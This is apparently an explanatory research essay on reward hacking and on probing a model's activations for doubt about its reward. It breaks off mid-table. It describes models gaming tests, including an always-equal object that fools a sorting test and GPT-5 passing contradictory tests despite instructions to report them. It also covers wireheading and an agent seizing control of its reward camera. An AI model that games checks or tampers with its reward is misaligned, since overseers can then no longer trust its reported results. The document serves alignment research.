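# Can we locate an AI agent's confidence in its own reward signal?

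## Rewards, graders and activations

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what the program does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The program is called the *agent*, and its *policy* is the rule that turns its input into probabilities over possible actions. For a large language model, the input is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, and its score is the *reward*. The *grader*, which produces the reward, can be a suite of software tests, a program that compares answers with an answer key, a person, or a reward model (a second network trained to predict which outputs people prefer).

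Graders make mistakes, and a mistaken score trains the agent as effectively as a correct one. The agent may have information about where its grader goes wrong, for example because it has read the faulty test or worked out a well-supported answer of its own. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, can recover some of what a model represents from the numbers it computes as it runs. The question is whether those numbers include an estimate of how trustworthy the reward is, and whether anyone can find it.

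### Observed and intended reward

The *observed reward*, written R, is the score that the agent's behaviour receives. The *intended reward*, written R*, is the score it would receive if the grader measured the designers' aim perfectly. Nobody has direct access to R*. Every grader that people can build is only a stand-in for human intent (Qwen Team, 2026, *The Verification Horizon*), and that intent is often vague until a counterexample exposes what the designers forgot to ask for. R* also depends on what the designers choose to reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, that if the designers care about valid reasoning, an answer that matches the answer key but was reached through flawed steps should not earn the reward.

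The running example is a model that has to write a function that sorts a list. The test runs the function on [3, 1, 2] and checks whether the result equals [1, 2, 3]. In Python, an object can define what it is equal to, so the model submits code that returns an object defined to equal anything. The test passes although the code has sorted nothing, so R = 1 and R* = 0. A test that first checked whether the result was an ordinary list would have caught this.

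The list is invented, but a real model has used the same trick. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. One altered test, for the web framework Django, required a single value to equal two different strings. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a small class that compares equal to any string, and both checks passed. On the repository tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time, despite instructions to stop and report flawed tests.

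*Reward hacking* is earning a high observed reward while failing the intended task. It takes many forms besides the always-equal object, and newer models do it too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a June 2026 review in which the coding-tool company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max to repair software. An auditor model classified 63% of the successful attempts as retrieving a known solution instead of deriving it.

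Graders also err by rejecting good work. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". In one audit that Gupta and Joshi report, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Software tests tend to err by accepting bad work instead. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests. Language models acting as judges also tend to do this, and some have approved a response consisting of a single colon.

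### How a score changes a model

Most open reasoning models today learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each task the model produces a group of attempts, and the grader scores them all. The training program then computes an *advantage* for each attempt:

advantage = (R − group average of R) / (group standard deviation of R)

Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. The program adjusts the weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable, limiting the size of each update. Earlier methods trained a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict how well an attempt would go. GRPO replaces that network with the group's average reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this average approximates the model's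 expected reward on that task.

Suppose the model makes five attempts at the sorting task. Two sort correctly, one returns the always-equal object, one puts the numbers in the wrong order and one crashes. The observed rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49.

| Attempt | R | Advantage from R | R* | Advantage if the grader had used R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
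| Correct sort | 1 | +0.82 | 1 | +1.22 |
| Correct sort | 1 | +0.82 | 1 | +1.22 |
| Always-equal object | 1 | +0.82 | 0 | −0.82 |
| Wrong order | 0 | −1.22 | 0 | −0.82 |
| Crash | 0 | −1.22 | 0 | −0.82 |

The faulty test turns a push away from the hack into an equally strong push towards it. It also weakens the push towards honest sorting, because honest attempts now score closer to the average. If all five attempts eventually use the hack, every score is 1, every advantage is zero, and the task no longer pushes the agent in either direction.

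The harm from a faulty grader depends heavily on whether the model can learn to trigger the fault. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions at random, which the model could not learn to trigger. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, still reached 72% on a standard mathematics test, against 76% with clean rewards. (Not every model is this tolerant, since a Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped.) In another experiment the grader wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", which a model can learn to write, and the share of problems solved on the first try fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

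### Whether the model sees its reward

In the procedure above, the score never enters the model's input. The model writes its attempts, the grader scores them, the training program changes the weights, and the next episode begins from a prompt with no record of the previous episode. The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) compares this to breeding dogs. Someone tells a hundred dogs to sit and breeds the ones that do. No dog is ever given a treat, but after enough generations the dogs sit on command.

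Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued more broadly that we should not assume an agent trained on reward will come to pursue reward. Reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and an agent can learn to put rubbish in a bin without representing the reward. On this view, the agent may have no internal representation of the reward that it could doubt. Turner restricted the argument to policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, and left open how it applies when training starts from a pretrained language model.

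That exception covers most of the systems discussed here. A language model is trained on text about unit tests, answer keys and reinforcement learning before its first scored episode, so it can form expectations about a score it will never see. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found that such expectations can drive behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described graders that reward a certain coding style and an authority, such as the developer, that prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents swapped the two styles. Each copy tended to write in the style its graders supposedly rewarded, and the tendency grew during a reinforcement learning run. This is good evidence that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without reading any score, but it leaves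 open whether the model ever considers the grader mistaken.

Some agents receive their rewards as input. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, its own past actions and rewards. Reinforcement learning set the network's weights over many tasks. After training, the network adapted to a new task by changing only its internal state. Given ten pulls on five unfamiliar slot machines, it collected an average reward of 6.7, compared with 5.0 for random choice and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a strategy from decision theory. Language models can also adapt to rewards included in the prompt. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a model all its earlier answers to a task with their numerical rewards. Its answers improved as this record grew, even when the same model had produced the rewards.

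Coding agents fall between the two arrangements. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual training set-up, in which the reward comes from hidden tests that run only on the agent's final work. But many agents can run visible tests as they work, and Zhong and colleagues let their agents submit repeatedly and told them which tests had failed. Such an agent sees something close to its observed reward before the episode ends.

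"Confidence in its reward" therefore means different things for different agents. An agent that has read its score, say a 1, can judge whether its work deserved it. A model that never reads its score can only predict what the score will be and whether it will be correct. While it writes the always-equal object, for example, it may represent that the test will accept the code and that this will be an error. The quantity to look for in both cases is *doubt about the reward*, the agent's own probability that R differs from R*, but the two cases need different experiments. When the agent reads its score, a researcher can look for a judgment at the place in the input where the score appears, and can change the score to see what else changes. A prediction could form anywhere between reading the task and finishing the answer, so there is no single obvious place to look for it.

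### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called *activations* or hidden states. The weights stay fixed while the model runs, but the activations depend on the input, so anything the model represents about the current task must appear in them. Each list can be pictured as a vector, an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions.

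A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that estimates one quantity from a model's activations. To build one for the sorting example, a researcher would record activations from many attempts, label each attempt as honest or hacked, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. The researcher would then test the probe on attempts not used in the fitting. Success shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the label, such as the length of the code.

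Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as an *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. If a probe gives two hacked attempts scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the hacked attempt scores higher in five of the six pairs of hacked and honest attempts, for an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare hacks are, so when nearly all attempts are honest, most of the alarms from a detector with a high AUROC can still be false.

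A *direction*, or concept vector, is a vector in activation space whose strength should track one concept. Researchers can get one from a fitted linear probe or from the difference between the average activations of hacked and honest attempts. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, and *ablation* removes the part of the activations that lies along it. If either intervention changes behaviour in the way expected for that concept, and a random vector of the same size has no such effect, that is reason to think the model was using the information. Calling the pattern a representation of doubt would require more than this.

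A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need the labels that a probe does, and researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. It is a network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few *features* from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. A person or another model then examines the texts on which a feature is most active and names it. The dictionary can miss concepts that the model has, so the absence of a "faulty test" feature would be weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

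A *natural language autoencoder* uses sentences instead of a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Their versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The descriptions are easy to read but often contain false details about the text the model was processing. General themes were more reliable than specifics, and claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more often true. The researchers could check only claims about the text, so it is harder to establish whether claims about what a model believes are accurate.

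In one of their experiments, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, turned the original and edited versions back into activations, and used the difference to steer the model at a single token. Odd answers became more common, and steering with a random vector had less effect. This changed the model's estimate of what the grader rewards. The researchers did not look for a separate estimate that the grader is wrong.

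### Uses in training

People who train models cannot compute R*, or they would use it as the reward, but they can add outside checks. The Qwen Team combined a filter for badly specified tasks with a monitor for suspicious behaviour. Across three variants of SWE-bench, the share of tasks resolved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share resolved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team still expects any fixed check to become less effective as models improve.

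If trainers could read an agent's doubt about its reward signal, they would gain a source of evidence that improves as the model becomes more capable. An agent that has spent an hour in a code repository may have noticed that a test demands the wrong behaviour, or that the expected output contains a typo. If its activations registered this, trainers could leave the episode out of the update, send it to a person, or repair the test. The same signal might also expose correct answers that a grader rejects, which a check for cheating would miss.

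Even models that hack often may not have such an estimate. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can hack from a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about how its work is scored. Such a model might have no doubts to detect. When the cheating is obvious in the output, as with the always-equal object, reading the code takes less work than reading the activations.

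## What it means to doubt a reward

Doubt about a reward is a probability. If a grader can only pass or fail an answer, the agent's doubt is

doubt = P(R ≠ R* | everything the agent has to go on)

The agent's evidence includes the task, its own answer, whatever it knows about the grader and, if it has read one, the score. The probability is the agent's own estimate, so it can be badly wrong. An agent may completely trust a broken test or distrust a sound one. When scores can take many values, R will rarely equal R* exactly, so doubt is the probability that the two differ by more than some amount that matters for the task.

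This number measures something different from the probability that the grader is faulty or the probability that the answer is wrong, though the three are easy to confuse. A short calculation shows how much they can differ.

### A faulty grader and an unlikely answer

Suppose an agent thinks that its grader has a 10% chance of being faulty and that a faulty grader accepts every answer. A sound grader accepts right answers 98% of the time and wrong ones 2% of the time. The agent submits an answer that it thinks has a 5% chance of being right, and the grader accepts it.

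A sound grader would accept such an answer with probability 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.068. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

P(faulty | accepted) = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.068) = 0.62

An agent that was 95% sure of its answer learns much less about the grader from the same verdict. A sound grader would have accepted that answer with probability 0.932, so the agent's probability that the grader is faulty rises only from 10% to 11%.

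Doubt about the score itself is different, because the score is wrong exactly when a wrong answer is accepted (R = 1) or a right answer is rejected.

| Confidence in the answer before grading | Verdict | Chance that the grader is faulty | Doubt about the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Accepted | 62% | 70% |
| 95% | Accepted | 11% | 0.6% |
| 5% | Rejected | 0% | 0.1% |
| 95% | Rejected | 0% | 28% |

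When the grader accepts the confident agent's answer, the agent has some reason to suspect the grader but almost none to doubt the score, because even a faulty grader that accepts everything scores a right answer correctly. If the grader rejects the answer, it cannot be one that accepts everything. The agent should still assign a 28% probability to the score being wrong, because even a sound grader sometimes rejects right answers.

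The table also shows that a probe fitted only to activations from accepted answers could not distinguish doubt about the reward from the agent's uncertainty about its answer, because the two are the same in those cases. When an answer is rejected, doubt instead rises with the agent's confidence in that answer.

If the fault persists from task to task, the evidence builds up quickly. If the grader accepts a second answer that the agent was only 5% sure of, the chance that the grader is faulty rises to 96%. An agent could also test the grader by submitting an answer that it knows is wrong. If the grader accepts it, that one verdict raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 85%.

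### When scores alone are not enough

The agent in this example started with a fair idea of how often graders fail and in what way, and with an opinion of its answer that did not come from the grader. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyzes what happens when an agent has neither advantage.

In their model an agent moves between states, or situations. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, which corresponds to R*, and a corruption function C that turns the true reward into the observed one:

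R(s) = C_s(R*(s))

In a sound state, C leaves the reward unchanged. One example of an unsound state is a shower where water shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, so that C turns every true reward into 1.

They measure an agent by its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the facts from the start. Their first theorem shows that if any pattern of true rewards and any pattern of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest worst-case regret any agent could have. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, in which a true reward of R* becomes 1 − R* and the corruption is reversed to match, so the observed rewards are the same. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so any gain in one is an equal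 loss in the other. If the robot suspects that the reward for showering is false and bakes cakes instead, it cannot rule out that the reward for cakes is the false one.

Assuming that faults are limited is not enough to keep an agent from failing almost completely. Everitt and colleagues assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and that good states are common. Their agent treats the observed reward purely as evidence and tries to maximize the true reward. It knows that some observed rewards are false, but it can't tell which ones. With ten states that might be corrupt, it can end up losing 0.9 of a possible 1 at every step. This happens when two states are corrupt, so that the state the agent likes best is really the worst and the state that looks worst is really the best.

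An ordinary agent learns about a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no other observation to check that reward against. Observing each state's reward from other states as well can provide that check. Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, a kitchen and a shower. Each has a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one room distorts what the robot observes. If the robot observes each room's reward only from inside that room, and sees 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. But if the robot can also observe each room's reward from the other room, and sees the same 0 and 1 from both, the true rewards must be 0 and 1, because any other answer would require both rooms to distort its observations.

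If at most q sources are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by majority vote among more than 2q sources, or from a single source that it knows to be safe. Sources could include people's actions, stories about what people value, and occasional careful evaluations.

Having more sources helps only if they do not all fail together. Three tests by a programmer who has misread the task may agree on the wrong answer, and Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent cannot distinguish a reward that is consistently corrupted everywhere from one that is not corrupted at all. The same problem affects an agent's confidence in its own answer. A model that can sort lists by hand can check the sorting test against its own judgment. But if months of training on that test have taught it that the always-equal object is a good answer, its judgment will largely repeat the test's result.

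### The stated reward as evidence

An agent can also learn about faults in its reward from the way people write reward functions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes a designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Alice tests a reward function on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which the reward function does not cover, and if it takes the function literally, it drives straight through.

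Their alternative is to treat the stated reward as an observation about the intended one. The agent assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the settings they have in mind, where "good" means good by the intended reward:

P(stated reward | intended reward, training maps) ∝ exp(β × average intended reward of the resulting behaviour)

β represents how competent the agent assumes the designer is. Applying Bayes' rule to the formula gives the agent a probability for each possible intended reward.

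A designer who is indifferent to lava and one who dreads it would be satisfied with the same reward function on maps without lava, so the agent can't tell from the function which of them wrote it. The agent can learn about grass, because a designer who liked grass would have been unhappy to see the robot avoid it. It therefore remains unsure about exactly the things the designer had no occasion to test.

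To act on this uncertainty, the agent samples possible intended rewards and chooses the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. Maximizing the average would ignore the spread, because it is equivalent to planning for a single averaged reward. In simulated grid worlds, this agent entered lava less often than one that optimized the stated reward as written, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no built-in lava category. It had more trouble when Alice defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and targets.

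One drawback of the method is that an agent this cautious would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would like it to ask the designer questions. Another is their assumption that designers' errors are simple and unsystematic. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines the method with the idea of several sources. The designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the robot treats these rewards as independent attempts to express the same intention.

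The sorting test is a good example of this. Whoever wrote it was presumably thinking of functions that return lists, whether sorted correctly or not. A pass is good evidence that such a function works, but it is weak evidence, like Alice's silence on lava, when the function returns an object whose equality check always returns true.

### What the reward is about

In both models the agent assumes that the reward stands for something other than the reward itself, such as a clean house or a safe route. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent cannot learn this from the reward. If people send a large reward because they are pleased with the state of the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

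Cohen explained the argument in an interview on Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, and software passes the number to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced. On the *distal* hypothesis, the reward is the number on the box. On the *proximal* hypothesis, it is the number the camera records. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the distal hypothesis is false. Cohen expects a sufficiently advanced agent to run some easy experiment of this kind and then devote itself to controlling what the camera records.

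The prediction assumes, among other things, that the agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do, and that it does not find the proximal hypothesis far less plausible from the outset. Cohen thinks a chess program would not meet the second assumption. "I am rewarded for winning" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that simulates a chess game and could be tampered with, so the program would never test the more complex theory. For an agent that already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras for its work, the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity.

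Two agents could respond to the sheet of paper in opposite ways. An agent that uses the reward as a clue to what the box displays should conclude that the reward is now wrong. If the agent has instead adopted the proximal hypothesis, it has just discovered how to get more reward. It has nothing to doubt, because it does not represent any aim that the reward could fail to match. People could try to correct such an agent with a button that marks certain rewards as invalid, but Cohen argues that the new evidence fits a slightly longer hypothesis just as well, namely that the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button.

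To doubt its reward, an agent must represent the intended result separately from the score. It could have an accurate model of its grader, including every fault, and still not do this.

### Hard cases

The definition gives an odd result for a reward that is noisy but right on average. Suppose an answer deserves 7 out of 10, and the grader tosses a coin to decide whether to add or subtract a point. Every score is wrong, so without a tolerance the agent's doubt should be 100%, yet the agent can still learn from the scores because they average 7. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this kind of noise from corruption because corrupt rewards can be wrong in the same direction every time, and averaging does not remove that error. Someone deciding whether to keep a grader would need to know the expected error, the average of R − R*, as well as the probability of an error.

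A reward can be rare without being doubtful. An agent that attempts very hard proofs may score 0 on almost every attempt, and those scores are correct if the proofs fail. A missing score is not a false score either. Rarity becomes dangerous when the grader is also faulty. If only one state has a high intended reward and the grader reports 0 there too, the agent could visit every state and never learn from the scores which state had the high reward.

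If a test is broken, the agent may be able to predict the scoring error before it receives a score. For example, if a test requires one value to equal two different strings, a model that reads it can be nearly certain that an honest attempt will fail and only a trick will pass. But a broken test does not make every score doubtful. A test that can be fooled by an object that always compares as equal still scores an honest sorting function correctly.

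If an agent fails a task and then overwrites its score with a 1, its doubt should be close to 100%, since it knows where the score came from. Researchers call this behaviour *wireheading*, and Everitt and colleagues treat it as another form of corruption. But interfering with a reward doesn't always justify doubt, because an agent that corrects a typo in the expected output may have made R accurate again.

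The problem is harder when the agent can also influence the evidence about what people want. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* mentions an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and earns reward when the user enters it correctly, so the algorithm has an incentive to tell the user the password. The paper shows that learning resembles Bayesian updating when an agent cannot influence the process by which it learns its reward function. An agent that can influence this process could reduce its doubt by arranging for favourable evidence, without making the score more accurate.

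Finally, an agent may dislike its grader's standards without doubting its reward, because R* depends on the designers' aim. If the designers want short answers, a low score for a long answer is accurate, however strongly the agent prefers long ones. Disagreement is harder to separate from doubt when the agent objects to a standard because it suspects that the designers would reject that standard too. An experimenter also has to decide whether the designers' aim covers only the outcome or also how the agent reached it. In the formal model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), reward depends only on outcomes, so a right answer from faulty reasoning deserves full marks.

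### Would training produce doubt?

There is a simple argument that a trained agent would come to represent doubt about its reward. To earn reward, the agent must predict what the grader will accept, and the grader sometimes accepts wrong answers. An agent that tracks the difference between what is accepted and what is correct will earn more than one that does not, so training will favour it.

The claim that the agent must predict acceptance has some experimental support. Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with its supposed graders over a training run. They also ran comparisons without a grader, setting the preferences of users, developers and a fictional EU regulation against one another, and the model's preferences among these authorities stayed small over the same run. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that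 it needed for the task. Whether a late version of the model behaved honestly depended heavily on what it believed graders reward, while this mattered much less for an early version.

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes the claim that a trained agent must learn to think about reward. Suppose an agent that puts away rubbish works in a room with blue walls. Nobody expects it to learn to think that tidying will lead to a blue wall, and Turner sees no better reason to expect it to think that tidying will lead to reward. Training that selects for reward selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in sight, an agent that heads for red objects scores as well as one that reasons about its score. Similarly, a model that has learned to sort lists can pass a sorting test without predicting whether it will pass.

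In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games. It has to find out during each game what counts as success, so it must treat something it observes, such as the points on the screen, as evidence about its goal. *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a network trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, in an environment that sometimes switches without warning. The network learns to change its behaviour after five failures in a row, which is as much evidence as a Bayesian would need to overcome the low prior probability of a switch. A grader that suddenly breaks is a hidden change of the same type, so an agent could in principle learn to infer it. Both arguments apply best to agents that see their results as they go, and they give less reason to expect such inferences in a model that never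 reads a score.

Passing the tests is different from being correct, but reward puts pressure on a model to represent the two separately only if they differ during training. If the tests are sound on every task the model practises, "this is correct" and "this will pass" always have the same truth value.

The weakest step is the claim that tracking the difference helps an agent earn reward. In the worked example, an agent should expect an answer that it is 5% sure of to have a 16% chance of passing. After the grader has accepted one such answer, the agent should expect the next to have a 65% chance. An agent that notices this can stop working on hard problems and submit guesses, so knowing that the grader is faulty helps it earn reward. Also judging that the accepted guess deserved to fail does not help, because the observed reward is the same either way. Reward alone therefore gives an agent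 reason to represent the faults of its grader and perhaps the quality of its answers. A model might represent both of these components of doubt without combining them into a single estimate.

Language models can learn the idea of a mistaken grader before reinforcement learning begins, because their training text includes bug reports about tests that require the wrong output, complaints about unfair marks and arguments over referees' decisions. Reinforcement learning does not have to build the idea from nothing, as it would in Turner's rubbish-collecting agent. Turner's argument is also mainly about what agents want, and a model could believe that a score will be wrong without caring about the score.

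A model can know that graders make mistakes without judging that this grader is making one now. The results of Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model can apply what it has read to its own situation, but they give less reason to think that doubt would change its behavior. When a model was told that its graders and its developer wanted opposite things, which amounts to being told that R and R* differ, it often followed the graders anyway.

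If doubt comes from pretraining, it should be detectable before any reinforcement learning, and it should appear whether a broken test is in someone else's project or determines the model's own reward.

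## When an activation pattern counts as a representation of doubt

If a model doubts its reward, some pattern in its activations should track that doubt, but other patterns could track it by accident. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that researchers sometimes call any activation vector a "representation". Every pattern qualifies in that loose sense, so there is nothing to prove. The stronger claim, which matters here, is that the model treats a score differently because of what the pattern indicates.

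Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives three conditions for the stronger sense of representation. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding's examples come from grammar, but the conditions also apply to doubt.

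### Information, use and error

A successful probe meets the first condition, but that condition is easy to meet. If an agent has read a test with a typo, its activations must encode the typo in some form, and a powerful enough probe could compute the consequences by itself. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore distinguishes information that is merely present from information a linear probe can read, and considers how complex a probe must be to extract it.

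To test whether a model uses the information its activations carry about a property, a researcher reduces that information, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If an intervention has removed the information that the subject is singular, the two words should become about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" instead, the intervention has disturbed something else. Harding checks for such side effects by confirming that probes for other properties still make roughly the same predictions. For doubt, the most important properties to check are confidence in the answer and predicted acceptance.

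A single probe can rely both on features that affect the model's output and on features that carry information but have little effect on it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed the model Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions falsely, then broke down a probe for truth into sparse-autoencoder features. When they ablated features that both the probe and the model's output depended on, the model's true-or-false answer flipped on 13% to 27% of statements. Ablating an equal number of features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The model still gave a valid answer every time, so the flips were not due to general damage.

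Even a clear effect doesn't establish what the pattern does. In one test by Tiwari and colleagues, 86 of 90 flips went from "true" to "false", so the ablation had removed evidence for "true" without making the model more honest. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend stating in advance what an intervention should change and what it should leave unchanged. They also warn that other parts of a network can compensate for an ablation, so a weak effect doesn't prove that the pattern had no effect before it was removed.

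To illustrate the third condition, Harding imagines that the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it misidentifies "waltzes" as a verb. If so, shifting the relevant activations towards "noun" should make BERT classify the sentence as grammatical.

An experimenter can create mistaken doubt by falsely telling the agent that a sound test contains a typo. If a pattern represents doubt, it should then strengthen even though the score is correct, and the agent should disregard the score. Weakening the pattern should make the agent rely on the score again. If the agent has overlooked a real fault in the test, its doubt should stay low, so a probe that flags the fault anyway is measuring something other than the agent's own estimate of the score's reliability.

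*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds this third condition redundant, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out on the ground that misrepresentation alone does not explain a failure. The condition is still useful for doubt, because without it we would count a detector of faulty scores as the agent's opinion of them.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* adds two requirements that also suit doubt. *Coherence* requires estimates to fit together. For instance, a higher estimate of confidence in a rejected answer should come with a higher estimate of doubt about the score. *Uniformity* requires the same pattern to work across subjects, so a pattern that registers mistakes in software tests but not in answer keys would at best represent doubt about software tests.

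The choice of labels matters for the same reason. Labels based on whether R really differs from R* train a probe to find grader errors, including errors the agent has missed. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used the model's own opinion instead. They showed the model a programming task with a proposed solution, recorded its activations at the end of the question, and had two other models score the assessment it then wrote. These labels follow the model's beliefs even when those beliefs are mistaken. But the resulting direction may track what the model is about to write, whether or not the model would act on it.

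### Controls for probes

A flexible probe can memorize its training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. These labels are unrelated to anything the probed network learned, so a probe can predict them well only by memorizing them.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Difference (*selectivity*) |
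|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes perform equally well on the real task, but the second could have achieved most of that performance by memorizing words. As a control in reward experiments, researchers could randomly label each programming task "faulty" or "sound". If a probe learned these labels nearly as well as the real ones, it would probably be recognizing individual tasks.

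*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such controls are unlike the real problem. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's label. Shuffling the real labels within groups gives a closer comparison. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this method to test probes that predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will help a model recover an answer when copied into another run. Early states help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another. In a reward experiment, shuffling labels among attempts at the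 same task would similarly show how much information a probe picks up about the individual attempt.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) notes that memorization is less of a concern for a direction computed as a difference between two averages and then tested on a separate dataset. But such a direction can still pick up the wrong concept if two concepts always occur together. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe to distinguish test questions from ordinary user requests, using test questions in a rigid benchmark format and requests in casual prose. When Devbunova rewrote the requests in the benchmark format, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. A probe trained on all four combinations of purpose and format made this mistake only 7.2% of the time.

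A probe for misleading rewards can rely on similar shortcuts. If every hack in the training data is an always-equal object, the probe may only detect code that redefines equality. Testing it on a type of fault that was absent from training can check for this. Beigi and colleagues did so with three exploits: the always-equal object, ending the program before a test can fail, and tampering with the test configuration. In all three, the grader accepts bad work, so a probe that transfers between them could still fail when the grader rejects good work.

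Researchers also need to know what a probe tells them that the output doesn't. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives a formal measure of how much a representation adds to a baseline. Here the baseline could be a simple classifier that sees the task, the answer and the test as text. If adding the activations doesn't improve its predictions, the probe may be relying on surface cues. A capable model reading the same text is a harder baseline to beat, and comparing the probe with it shows whether the probe is needed in practice. Even if that model matches the probe, the agent may still have doubts, since the agent and the model could have reached the same conclusion from the same text.

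The baseline for interventions is again a random direction of the same strength. Harding also suggests using random interventions to decide how much disturbance to other properties is tolerable.

### Why doubt is hard to read linearly

These controls would be enough for many concepts. Doubt has a further problem, which comes from its logical structure. With a pass-or-fail grader, an answer can be correct or wrong, and the grader can accept or reject it:

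| Answer | Verdict | R* | R | R − R* | Does the reward mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepted | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Wrong | Accepted | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Correct | Rejected | 1 | 0 | −1 | Yes |
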